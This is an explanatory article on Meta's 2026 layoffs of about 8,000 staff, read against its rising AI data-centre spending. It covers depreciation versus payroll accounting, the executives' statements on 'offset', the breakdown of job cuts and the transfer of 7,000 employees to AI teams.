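# Meta's 2026 layoffs as a way to offset AI capital spending

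## How do payroll and data centres appear in Meta's accounts?

Meta Platforms is the American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In 2026 it laid off about a tenth of its staff while spending more than ever on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence. On 23 April, Meta told employees that it would cut about 8,000 jobs. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, wrote that day that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026). Whether they did depends partly on what "offset" means in accounting terms, because companies record spending on wages and servers differently.

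Gale runs human resources. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, and Susan Li, its chief financial officer, speak to investors after each quarter's results, as they did on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026).

People use Meta's apps mostly for free, and advertisers pay to reach them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, nearly 98%, came from advertising. The audience is still growing, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) put it at 3.64 billion people a day in September 2026. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and similar hardware, brought in $2.2 billion in 2025 and lost $19.2 billion. Advertising therefore eventually has to pay for the engineers, the headsets and the data centres.

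### Ten billion dollars of wages, ten billion dollars of servers

Suppose Meta spends $10 billion on wages this year and another $10 billion on servers that it expects to use for five years. Each payment reduces its cash by $10 billion.

To calculate profit, accountants subtract all of this year's wages from this year's revenue, because the work was done this year. They spread the cost of the servers over five years, because the servers will keep running after this year. Each year's share of that cost is called depreciation.

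| | Cash paid this year | Charge against this year's profit | Charge in each of the next four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of wages | $10 billion | $10 billion | none |
| $10 billion of servers | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings is capital expenditure, or capex. Meta's capex figure includes principal payments on finance leases, long leases that work much like buying in instalments. Capex enters total expenses only as depreciation, alongside pay, electricity, rent, legal bills and everything else the company charges against revenue in the period.

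Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, is revenue minus total expenses. In 2025, Meta had revenue of $201.0 billion and expenses of $117.7 billion, leaving operating income of $83.3 billion. Its published income statement has no payroll line because Meta groups expenses by purpose: $57.4 billion for research and development, $36.2 billion for the cost of delivering its services, and about $12 billion each for administration and for marketing and sales. Those totals include both salaries and depreciation.

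Free cash flow measures how much cash the business produced after paying for its property and equipment. Meta calculates it by taking the cash from its operations ($115.8 billion in 2025) and subtracting purchases of property and equipment ($69.7 billion) and principal payments on finance leases ($2.5 billion). That left $43.6 billion for dividends, share buybacks and debt.

Operating income and free cash flow moved in opposite directions in 2025. Free cash flow fell by about 16%, from $52.1 billion, because capex rose from $39.2 billion to $72.2 billion. Operating income rose 20%, since it reflected only $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the same kind of charge for intangible assets) rather than the full capex. The contrast was sharper in the third quarter of 2026, for which Xinhua reported operating income of $13.0 billion, even after a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement,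 and free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion.

Some of the delay comes from construction. Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use, so a data centre can use up cash for months or years before it reduces profit. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, put construction in progress at $61.0 billion at the end of March, nearly a quarter of the original cost of all its property and equipment. Depreciation follows once assets are ready, and on servers and network equipment it rose to $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from $2.6 billion a year earlier.

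### How long does a server last?

The example used five years as a round number. Meta assumes a useful life of 5.5 years for most of its servers and network equipment, which lowers the yearly charge on a $10 billion purchase from $2 billion to about $1.8 billion.

Meta has lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers several times. It used four years until 2022, when it moved to 4.5 years and then, two quarters later, to five, according to The Stack. It moved to 5.5 years in January 2025. That change reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1 a share, according to Meta's annual report, as quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta's first-quarter filing for 2026 reported no material change to its accounting policies, so the figure was presumably still 5.5 years when the layoffs came.

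The $2.92 billion was about a fifth of the $13.9 billion growth in Meta's operating income in 2025. It came from a revised estimate of how long Meta's equipment lasts, not from cheaper servers or layoffs. Li described the change to investors as an efficiency gain. Ravi Gomatam, an accountant quoted in The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), said there may be good reasons for a longer life, but that it also "decreases the depreciation in the short run and improves the bottom line".

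Fortune (2026) reported one critic's estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, sooner than the longer lives used in company accounts. By then, it no longer earns enough to cover its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. On that view, depreciation on $10 billion of servers should be $3.3 billion a year, and the profits Meta and its rivals now report are too high. The estimate covers the industry as a whole, and a company that still has a use for its older machines could reasonably depreciate them over a longer period. The disagreement is large enough to matter for reported profit, but it doesn't affect how much cash the companies have spent on the hardware.

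### Two things that "offset" can mean

A company that cuts its payroll to offset its spending on data centres might be trying to save cash, protect its profit, or both. The same layoff can serve one of these aims well and the other badly.

In cash, the exchange is one for one. Ten billion dollars that Meta does not pay in wages will buy $10 billion of servers.

A cut in wages offsets much more capital spending in reported profit than in cash. With servers depreciated over five years, as in the earlier example, a $10 billion cut in annual pay raises this year's operating income by $10 billion, enough to offset a year's depreciation on $50 billion of equipment. If the jobs stay cut, the savings also offset the depreciation on that equipment in each of the following years. A finance chief who has to report steady profits could conclude that fairly modest layoffs pay for a great deal of hardware.

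But companies in an AI race keep buying servers. Suppose Meta bought $50 billion of them every year and depreciated each purchase evenly over five years. The yearly depreciation charge would rise by $10 billion a year, from $10 billion in the first year to $50 billion in the fifth, when it would equal the yearly purchase. A payroll cut that covered the whole charge in the first year would cover only a fifth of it four years later. Because depreciation postpones much of the cost, Meta would have to find other ways to offset the later charges.

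In January 2026, Meta forecast total expenses of $162–169 billion for the year, at least $44 billion more than in 2025. It also told investors to expect operating income above the 2025 level, which meant revenue would have to grow by more than expenses. Meta expected infrastructure to cause most of the increase in expenses, followed by employee pay. Infrastructure expenses include depreciation, the cost of running data centres and the fees Meta pays other companies for cloud computing. Running costs and cloud fees reduce profit straight away, just as wages do. Fortune (2026) reported that total expenses rose 35% to $33.4 billion in the first quarter, and that Li again pointed to infrastructure and pay.

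### Pay in shares

Meta gives employees much of their pay in shares, not all in cash as in the example, and they typically receive the shares in instalments over several years. Accountants treat the shares as an expense because they are payment for work, but the employee receives no cash. This expense was $20.4 billion in 2025, about 17% of total expenses and more than the depreciation on all of Meta's servers and buildings.

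Share-based pay lowers operating income but not cash from operations. An engineer might cost Meta $200,000 a year in salary and another $200,000 a year in shares. If the engineer leaves and Meta doesn't fill the post, operating income rises by $400,000 a year, but free cash flow before tax rises by only $200,000.

Paying employees in new shares slightly reduces existing owners' stake in the company, and Meta has often spent cash buying shares back ($26.2 billion in 2025, though nothing in the last quarter of that year). Employees also owe income tax when their shares vest, so Meta withholds some of the shares and pays the tax authorities in cash. In the first quarter of 2026, it issued 16 million shares, withheld 8 million, and paid $4.4 billion in this way. These payments totalled $18.4 billion in 2025.

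Meta lists these tax payments under financing, next to dividends and buybacks, so free cash flow excludes them. Subtracting them from 2025 free cash flow of $43.6 billion leaves about $25 billion. Layoffs should eventually reduce the payments, because fewer employees will have shares coming due, and that saves some cash that free cash flow doesn't count. Even so, because of share-based pay, cutting staff raises profit more than it raises free cash flow. Depreciation also favours profit, since buying servers at first reduces free cash flow far more than it reduces profit.

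### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Meta had made deep cuts once before, and for close to the opposite reason.

On 9 November 2022, Zuckerberg (2022) announced in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* that Meta would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. The company had around 87,000 employees and had not made sweeping cuts since its founding in 2004, according to Michigan Public (2022). Zuckerberg said he had misread the pandemic and took responsibility for the mistake. By his account, online shopping and Meta's revenue surged when people stayed at home, and he sharply increased investment because he believed the change was permanent. Online commerce then returned to its earlier trend, the economy weakened, competition grew, and Meta lost some of the data it had used to target and measure ads.

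In the message, Zuckerberg listed Meta's "AI discovery engine", which recommends posts and videos, among a handful of priorities that would receive more resources. But he was looking for savings in data centres as well as payroll. He told staff that Meta had to become "more capital efficient", and that he was reviewing its infrastructure spending because he believed it could keep its advantage there "while spending less".

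Layoffs cost money before they save any. Meta gave its departing US employees 16 weeks of base pay, two more weeks for every year of service and six months of health cover. TechHQ's *Meta layoffs* reported that the company's restructuring cost $4.2 billion in the last quarter of 2022, which also covered ending office leases early and reworking data-centre plans.

Zuckerberg told investors on 1 February 2023 that the theme for 2023 would be "the year of efficiency". Six weeks later he announced another 10,000 job cuts and closed 5,000 unfilled posts. DW's *Facebook parent company Meta to cut further 10,000 jobs* (2023) reported that Meta aimed to cut its costs by about $5 billion, to between $89 billion and $95 billion. Total expenses for 2023 were slightly below that range, at $88.2 billion, according to InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, an AI-generated walkthrough of Meta's latest annual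 report.

The two rounds cut more than 21,000 jobs from a headcount of 87,000, which would have left roughly 66,000. Headcount then rose to 74,067 at the end of 2024, according to InvestSkill, and 78,865 at the end of 2025, according to Meta. By that rough count, Meta had added back about three-fifths of the jobs it cut. Capex grew much faster over the same period, from about $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025.

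## What did the April 2026 memo say, and what did "offset" mean?

Reports of layoffs at Meta began almost six weeks before Gale wrote to staff on 23 April. In mid-March three unnamed sources told Reuters that Meta was planning layoffs of 20% or more. Top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning for them, but had not settled the date or final number. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called this "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", according to Dawn's *Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026), which carried the Reuters story.

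The next report, Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026), dated 17 April, gave 20 May as the target date for the first round and put its size at about 10% of the workforce, or close to 8,000 people. Its sources expected further cuts in the second half of the year. Meta declined to comment.

Gale's memo came six days later. Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026) printed it in full. Gale wrote that she would normally have wanted "to nail down more details" first, but was sharing what she could "since this has leaked". The memo confirmed the date and the 10% figure that Reuters had already reported. She didn't identify the leak or say which teams would lose people.

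She wrote in the memo that the layoffs would affect "around 10%" of employees, but did not give the figure of 8,000. Reporters calculated that number from Meta's headcount, which was about 77,900 at the end of March. A tenth of that is closer to 7,800.

The memo also included a new measure, the closure of about 6,000 open roles. This put nobody out of work because the roles were vacant, but Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta had intended to fill them. Together, the layoffs and closures left Meta with roughly 14,000 fewer posts than it had planned, equal to nearly 18% of its workforce.

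In the United States, Meta offered laid-off employees 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of employment. The formula was the same as in 2022, but Meta now promised 18 months of health coverage instead of six. It would pay for COBRA, which lets Americans stay on an employer's health plan after they leave. Employees elsewhere would get similar packages that varied by country.

Gale told staff that everyone else would have to wait until 20 May, when those affected would get an email at their work and personal addresses. She acknowledged that this meant "nearly a month of ambiguity".

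### The "other investments"

Gale explained the layoffs in one sentence, writing that they were "part of our continued effort to run the company more efficiently" and were also meant "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making".

Efficiency and offsetting are different reasons for layoffs. A company can become more efficient without buying anything, if it finds that ten people can do what twelve did before. A company that cuts jobs to offset other spending may lay off people whose work is useful. Gale's next sentence fits the second reason better. She called the decision "not an easy tradeoff" and said that Meta would lose people who had made "meaningful contributions". Meta would have been giving up less if it had simply found that it didn't need them.

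In the memo, she didn't say what the other investments were or mention AI, data centres, capital spending or any sum of money. Business Insider's story that day, *Meta is laying off 10% of its entire staff next month* (2026), called the investments "unspecified" and suggested they might include huge data centres and pay packages for top AI researchers.

Data centres are capital spending, while researchers' pay is payroll. Reuters had reported in March that some researchers' pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over four years. To the extent that Gale had those in mind, Meta was letting some employees go to pay others more, rather than to fund data centres. Her wording would also cover acquisitions, such as the AI start-up Manus, for which Reuters reported a price of at least $2 billion.

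### Who brought AI into it?

Gale had been vague about what the layoffs would offset, but on 23 April reporters named AI spending. Bloomberg's first story opened by saying that Meta wanted to "offset its heavy spending on artificial intelligence". In a longer Bloomberg story, *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, Wagner and Ford (2026) were more careful and wrote that Meta had "alluded to" its AI spending. The Washington Examiner's *Meta to cut roughly 8,000 employees as it plans massive AI budget* (2026) went further than either and said the cuts were meant to shore up Meta's finances for more AI spending.

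A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the American broadcaster NPR that the published memo was accurate (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*), but the company declined to comment on the memo when Business Insider asked.

Still, the reporters had good grounds for the inference. In January, Meta had forecast that its capex would nearly double, mostly because of AI. In March, Reuters had already described the planned layoffs as a way to "offset costly artificial intelligence infrastructure bets" and to prepare for the efficiency of "AI-assisted workers". Nearly six weeks later, Gale also used the word "offset" and gave the same two reasons, but without mentioning AI in either. The match could be chance, since "offset" is a common business word, but it seems more likely that Reuters' sources had heard how executives were justifying the plan.

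### What Li told investors

Meta's executives made the connection themselves on 29 April, when they presented the first-quarter results. According to the official transcript, Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li brought up the layoffs while explaining how Meta allocates its capital. She described its new data centres, component deals and cloud computing contracts, and said that the cloud and infrastructure deals had added $107 billion to Meta's contractual commitments in a single quarter.

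She then said that Meta remained committed to operating efficiently "as we grow our infrastructure spend" and planned to cut the number of employees in May. She expected a leaner company to move more quickly "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making".

Li kept Gale's verb and put infrastructure at the front of the passage. She also weakened the claim a little by saying the layoffs would be "helping to offset" the investments, which could be true even if they offset only a small part.

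A minute or so later, Li said Meta was raising its 2026 capex guidance by $10 billion at both ends, to $125–145 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. Meta left its January forecasts for total expenses and operating income unchanged. Li didn't say whether the expenses forecast had already allowed for layoffs, and its range was $7 billion wide, so it can't be used to work out how much Meta expected to save.

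Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li how much of the 10% cut came from using AI and how much from "the need to stay fit". Li didn't give a breakdown. She said that nobody knew the best size for the company, that AI tools were raising engineers' output, and that Meta was inclined to use them to build more products. At the same time, she said, Meta was making very significant investments in infrastructure and wanted to keep operating efficiently.

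Zuckerberg did not mention the layoffs in his prepared remarks. But while discussing how AI was changing the way Meta works, he talked about "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be" and said that one or two people could now build in a week what used to take dozens of people months. An investor who heard only Zuckerberg might have concluded that Meta was cutting jobs because AI let it work with fewer people, rather than because it needed the money for infrastructure, as Li's remarks might have suggested.

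### What Zuckerberg told staff

The next day, Zuckerberg adopted Li's explanation at a company-wide meeting, where he spoke to employees directly about the layoffs for the first time since the story broke in March. Reuters listened to the meeting, and Allwork.Space's *CEO Zuckerberg Admits Meta Cut Jobs To Fund AI Push* (2026) carried its report.

He said Meta's "two major cost centers" were "compute infrastructure" (compute means computing power) and "people-oriented things". If Meta invested more in one, he said, it would have "less capital to allocate to the other", so it did need to "take down the size of the company somewhat".

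He also said that getting employees to work more efficiently with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", and that the cuts were unrelated to Meta's reorganisation of teams around AI. He then hedged, saying "we'll see how all this stuff trends".

At the same meeting, Gale spoke more generally, telling staff that the business was strong but "priorities change" and "competition is fierce", and that Meta would keep managing its costs. She would not promise that these layoffs were the last, according to People Matters' *Meta HR chief says “can’t say there are no more layoffs”*, which relayed Business Insider's account.

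A week before the layoffs, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, acknowledged in a question session that a great many employees were still anxious about their futures. "I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that", he said, according to a recording described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times story.

In a note to the whole company on 20 May, Zuckerberg called AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and said success wasn't guaranteed, but he did not repeat the argument about computing and people. He conceded that "we haven't been as clear as we aspire to be in our communication". He also wrote that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, as Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026) reported.

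Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* attributed another line to that note, saying Meta was reducing headcount "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making". The line is not in the note's full text, which Business Insider published in *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Said About Future Layoffs at Meta* (2026). It probably comes from the notice to laid-off employees, since Engadget also quotes guidance on severance and visas. If so, the notice repeated Gale's original wording without naming the investments, three weeks after Zuckerberg had named them at the meeting.

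### Was the press right about AI?

Readers who took "other investments" to mean AI on 23 April were right, at least about the largest part of the spending. Li's statement, which is on the official record, and Zuckerberg's blunter one both connect the layoffs to infrastructure. Meta's infrastructure also runs its ordinary feeds and advertising, but Li told investors that the new capacity was for training future models and running AI products for billions of people.

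Another reason Zuckerberg's remarks are good evidence is that he gained little by telling employees they were losing their jobs to pay for computers. His denial that AI tools were behind the cuts deserves more caution, because he had an obvious motive for it. Meta had just started recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and many employees were furious. It would have been hard for him to tell them in the same week that the agents would replace them.

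The Next Web, a technology news site, read the meeting as a direct trade of jobs against the spending Meta had announced the day before. Its article, *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*, describes the two costs as drawing on one pool of capital. But the extra $10 billion of capex can't have been the original cause of the layoffs, because executives were planning them by mid-March and Reuters had reported their date and size before Meta raised its forecast. If capex drove the decision, it was the capex Meta had announced in January.

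Zuckerberg's argument also has a gap, because spending more on computers leaves less for people only if total spending is fixed, and Meta's wasn't. The company expected its expenses to rise by at least $44 billion in 2026, had $81.2 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, and could borrow. So there must have been some limit he didn't state, perhaps on how much cash Meta would use, how far it would let profit fall, or how much its shareholders would tolerate. The meaning of "offset" depends on which limit he had in mind.

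### What "offset" could mean

The most literal reading of "offset" is that the layoffs pay for the investment, with Meta spending on servers what it saves on wages. Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs* took it this way, and its headline continued "to pay for AI infrastructure". Zuckerberg's comments about having less capital to allocate also point this way. On this reading, the cash saved should be compared with capital spending.

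Li's words fit better with an attempt to limit the growth of expenses. Infrastructure was pushing up Meta's expenses, but she had told investors to expect operating income to rise anyway. A smaller payroll would make that goal easier to meet, even if the savings paid for very few of the servers. This reading also fits the decision to close 6,000 open roles, which doesn't cut Meta's current spending but does keep next year's expenses below what they would have been.

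The payroll savings from a layoff cover a much larger share of one year's depreciation than of the assets' purchase price. An executive thinking of depreciation could therefore call the savings an offset in good faith, while an employee who compared them with the capex figure in the newspaper would think the claim absurd.

A third possibility is that the layoffs were meant to reassure investors that a company spending this much could still cut costs. Fortune (2026) described four years of layoffs at Meta as the company balancing "its AI ambitions with investor unease". Meta's shares fell about 9% in after-hours trading on 29 April, when it raised its capex forecast. By contrast, Semafor noted that the shares had gone up "virtually every time" Meta announced job cuts. If reassurance was the aim, the amount saved would matter less than whether shareholders continued to tolerate the spending.

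No Meta executive gave that last reason, and it would be strange if one had. But it is compatible with the others. A finance chief usually wants to protect operating income because investors are watching, and the same billion dollars can also go towards servers.

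## Who lost their jobs, and who was moved?

Meta's staff in Singapore, its Asian hub, received the first layoff emails at 4 a.m. local time on 20 May. Employees in Europe and the United States were due to get theirs early in the morning in their own time zones, and Meta encouraged staff to work from home, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Begins 8,000 Global Job Cuts in Asian Hub of Singapore* (2026). The emails repeated Gale's phrase about efficiency, according to VCPost's *Meta Claims Layoffs Are Part of ‘Continued Effort’* (2026).

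The layoffs reached Singapore first because of its time zone. *Meta cuts 8,000 jobs, including more than 100 in Singapore* (Salim, 2026) reports that former employees put the number there at more than 100. Meta didn't answer the newspaper's question about the figure. Most of the people who lost their jobs worked in the United States, where two states accounted for more than half of the total.

### Two more months on the books

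A US federal law, the WARN Act, generally requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers must also notify the state, and states publish the filings, which show where the jobs were. Sixty days from 20 May was 19 July, so many of the Americans who got the email would have remained Meta employees until about then.

Meta cut nearly 1,400 jobs around Seattle. The American Bazaar (2026) reported 699 at its Bellevue office, 259 at two Seattle offices and 206 in Redmond. The area had been central to Meta's work on virtual reality, and Meta employed about 8,800 people there at its peak. The cut is about 16% of even that peak workforce, well above the 10% for the company as a whole. That would fit a further retreat from virtual reality, but the office counts don't show which teams lost people.

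### Managers and engineers

The filings from California and Washington also gave job titles. Business Insider's June analysis of them covered 4,665 positions, about 58% of the 8,000, and IBTimes UK's *Meta Layoffs Reveal Managers And Engineers Paid The Highest Price For AI* relayed the results.

| Job | Positions cut | Share of the 4,665 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | more than 1,400 | about 30% |
| Software engineers who weren't managers | nearly 1,000 | about 21% |
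| Data scientists | 419 | 9% |
| Product management | 301 | 6% |
| Marketing | fewer than 100 | 2% or less |
| Sales | fewer than 50 | 1% or less |
| Everyone else | roughly 1,400 to 1,500 | about 30% |

Nearly half of the managers ran software engineering teams. Those managers and the engineers together account for around 1,650 people, more than a third of the list.

These numbers alone don't prove that Meta singled out any group. Many of those who lost their jobs were software engineers, but that may be mainly because Meta employs so many of them. Meta almost certainly did cut managers at a higher rate than other staff. If it had cut them at the same rate, those offices would have had roughly one manager for every two or three other employees, and few companies have nearly that many.

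Meta had been trying to flatten its management structure for some time. In 2023 Zuckerberg complained about "managers managing managers", and in January 2026 he told investors that Meta was "elevating individual contributors and flattening teams". (An individual contributor is an employee who doesn't manage anyone.) Shortly before the May layoffs, Gale told staff in a memo, quoted by The American Bazaar, that many parts of the company could now work with "a flatter structure with smaller teams of pods/cohorts". She said the heads of many departments had drawn up their new structures using "AI native design principles".

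IBTimes UK took the small numbers of layoffs in marketing and sales as a sign that Meta was protecting the jobs closest to its revenue. That may be right, but the other 42% of the layoffs, outside California and Washington, could include many more salespeople. Meta does much of its engineering in those two states, while advertising salespeople often work near their clients in other cities and countries.

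Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, told Business Insider that the economics no longer supported engineering teams as large as technology companies once kept. The big companies used to hire aggressively, partly to keep talented people away from competitors. Engineers hired partly for that reason are obvious candidates for layoffs when money gets tighter.

Meta's layoffs largely spared the technical teams working on AI infrastructure, on the large general-purpose models behind its AI products, and on making money from AI, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting in Layoff Check's *Meta Layoffs*.

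### The 7,000 transfers

On 18 May, two days before the layoffs, Meta announced it would move about 7,000 other employees to new teams working on AI, including AI products and agents, according to The Online Citizen's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 staff in AI overhaul* (2026). An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, then testing the result.

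The best documented of the new units is Applied AI Engineering, led by Maher Saba, a vice president of engineering who reports to Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The unit existed before the announcement, and in April Quartz (2026) described it as a division for building coding agents, with engineers drawn from across the company. Early in May, Meta began enlisting hundreds more, and some workers called the process a "Draft", as in conscription.

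Around the time of the layoffs, Saba's team had about 2,000 employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *'We've made mistakes'* (Dunham, 2026), citing Wired, put the team at roughly 6,500 engineers by mid-June. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the team. If they aren't, the team more than tripled in a month and took in well over half of the people Meta was moving.

Its job was to build AI tools using the recordings Meta had begun making of its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. Some of the work was more mundane, and engineers told Wired that they felt Meta had forced them into writing puzzles and code for training AI models. For an experienced engineer who had been building Instagram features, for example, this was a different occupation.

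*Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026) lists two other new groups, the Agent Transformation Accelerator and Agent Data and Optimization, which would work on agents and model development.

Meta chose the people it moved and presented the choice as a compliment. In emails seen by Business Insider, it told recipients that it had "identified" them as people who could help the new team, and said, "This is a reflection of your impact". Meta also said that those who joined Saba's group would be safe from the layoffs. By then, everyone at the company knew that one employee in ten would lose their job on 20 May, but almost nobody knew who, so it's hard to tell who moved willingly and who felt they had to.

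The unit also shows how Meta could do without so many managers. Saba's team had about 50 workers for each manager. At that ratio, 6,500 people need 130 managers, compared with 650 at ten workers per manager. James Stanier, a technology executive quoted by Dunham, warned that at 50 to one the manager could "no longer be the communication hub". If every decision still had to go through that one person, the team would stall.

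On 12 June, after weeks of protest inside the company, Zuckerberg wrote in a memo to staff that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more", and said Meta would reduce the number of people reporting to each manager. He also said that creating new roles had let Meta shrink its existing teams, because it could "transfer some people back" if it had cut a team too deeply.

That remark connects the transfers to the layoffs more closely than Meta's announcements had. Existing teams lost people to both the layoffs and the AI units. Together, the two moves affected around 15,000 people, or 19% of the workforce, close to the "nearly 20%" that Reuters had reported. But the 7,000 who were transferred stayed on the payroll, so a team left short-staffed could in principle ask for some of them back, which it couldn't do with the 8,000 who were laid off.

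### The smaller cuts before May

Meta had already made two rounds of layoffs in 2026. In January it cut 10% to 15% of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and hardware division, and shut several game studios, according to Quartz. WARN Firehose's *Meta/Facebook Layoffs* lists a filing from that month for 331 workers in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle.

In March, Meta cut about 700 more positions across at least five divisions. California filings for 124 jobs in Burlingame and 74 in Sunnyvale are probably from that round. The Burlingame jobs ended on 22 May, a few days after Meta gave notice to thousands of people in the May round.

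Meta cut jobs in January to reduce its commitment to a business that was losing money, a narrower purpose than that of the May cut. The cuts had spread to several divisions by March and across the company by May.

### Counting the employees

The headcount Meta reports at the end of each quarter includes people who are working out their notice, so the June figure hardly reflects the May layoffs.

| End of | Reported headcount | Without the May layoffs' staff under notice |
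|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 78,865 | 78,865 |
| March 2026 | 77,986 | 77,986 |
| June 2026 | 75,472 | about 67,500 |
| September 2026 | 66,775 | 66,775 or slightly fewer |

Meta reported 75,472 employees as of 30 June, only 1% fewer than a year earlier, and recorded $1.18 billion of severance in the same results. It said the headcount still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs, most of whom would no longer be counted by the end of September. Subtracting all 8,000 leaves about 67,500.

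Meta's headcount fell by about 2,500 between March and June. The May layoffs can't explain this decline, because the June total still included the people laid off in May. The March round might account for several hundred. The rest were probably people who left for ordinary reasons and whom Meta didn't replace, as one would expect after it closed 6,000 open roles in April.

Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, that headcount had dropped to 66,775 by 30 September, 15% lower than a year before. That is about 700 below the adjusted June figure. Because notice rules differ by country, the September total may still have included a few of the May group, in which case the number of continuing staff was slightly lower. Meta may well have hired or rehired some people over the summer, but more left than joined.

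Meta's workforce shrank by about 12,100 people over nine months. The announced 10% cut accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. The remaining 4,000 or so came from the smaller layoff rounds and from departing employees Meta didn't replace, and these losses got far less attention.

This left Meta with 66,775 employees, nearly the same number as after its last big round of cuts. It had 67,317 at the end of 2023, according to Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)*. Headcount started growing again the following year, so the latest reduction may not be permanent either.

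### A smaller company or a different one?

Meta both reduced its workforce and shifted employees into AI work. The May layoffs and the transfers took about 15,000 people out of their old teams. About 7,000 of them, a little under half, moved to AI teams, and the rest were laid off. Headcount should have stayed roughly level if Meta had only wanted a different mix of skills, since new AI jobs would have replaced the ones it cut, and it had no need to transfer 7,000 people if it only wanted to be smaller.

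This is approximate, because some of the people Meta laid off may already have been working on AI, and some of those it moved may have gone back since June. Still, Meta moved 7,000 people into AI work in one spring, which is a large share, about a tenth of the workforce that remained in September.

Only the reduction in headcount offsets other spending. An engineer who moves from Instagram to Applied AI Engineering costs Meta as much as before, and possibly more if the new work uses a lot of computing power.

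In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's expense for pay in shares was $7.7 billion, up 58% from a year earlier, while headcount was down 1%. The laid-off employees were still in that headcount, and share grants to departing staff may have raised the expense, so the comparison exaggerates any change in normal pay. Still, such a large increase suggests that Meta wanted fewer employees and was willing to pay some of them much more, rather than simply trying to save money on staff.

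## What was the "major AI acceleration," and what was the money for?

Twelve weeks before Gale's memo, Zuckerberg told investors why Meta was about to spend so much. "We are now seeing a major AI acceleration", he said on 28 January, according to Meta's transcript of the call. He said he expected 2026 to be "a year where this wave accelerates even further", which Business Chief's *Meta's Profit Surge* also quoted.

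Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, treated the remark as a prediction about Meta, writing that Zuckerberg expected his company to experience the acceleration as it raced to catch up. Zuckerberg was describing a broader wave of AI progress that had already begun. In 2025 Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the best available.

Meta had begun rebuilding its AI work the previous summer. Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, to head a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By January the division had not released a model. Zuckerberg said he expected its first models to be good, but that it was more important that they would "show the rapid trajectory that we're on". He expected Meta to push the frontier (the most capable models anyone has at a given time) over the course of the year.

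He had two main uses in mind. One was what he calls "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows a person's history, interests and relationships and can act on their behalf. The other was to merge large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with the systems that choose what people see on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based social network. He called the current systems "primitive compared to what will be possible soon". Merging them with language models would improve a business that already makes a great deal of money, whereas personal superintelligence would be a new product that Meta would have to find a way to make money from.

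### What the forecast covered

On the same day, Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, 59% to 87% more than the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It said the growth would support "our Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts and core business" but didn't say how much would go to each.

Meta's core business, its apps and the advertising on them, needs a lot of computers whether or not the company has a frontier AI lab. Many of those computers run AI, since software that learns from people's behaviour picks the next video and the next ad. So it's fair to call most of the capex AI spending in a loose sense, but not all of it is for building new models.

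Business Chief reported that Meta had spent roughly $140 billion on "AI-related projects" over the past three years. Meta's total capex for 2023, 2024 and 2025 was about $139 billion, so that figure seems to include all the buildings and servers the company bought, even those used for other purposes, such as storing users' photos.

According to Business Chief, most of the 2026 money would go on data centres, servers and networking equipment. The servers hold the specialised chips that do the calculations. The networking equipment connects thousands of those chips so they can work on one model together, and the data centre houses, powers and cools the equipment. Goldman's article also listed talent among the causes of the rising capex, but researchers' pay isn't part of capex.

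Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be good at building AI infrastructure as well as using it. He pointed investors to a new organisation, Meta Compute, and said that being the most efficient builder would become a strategic advantage.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

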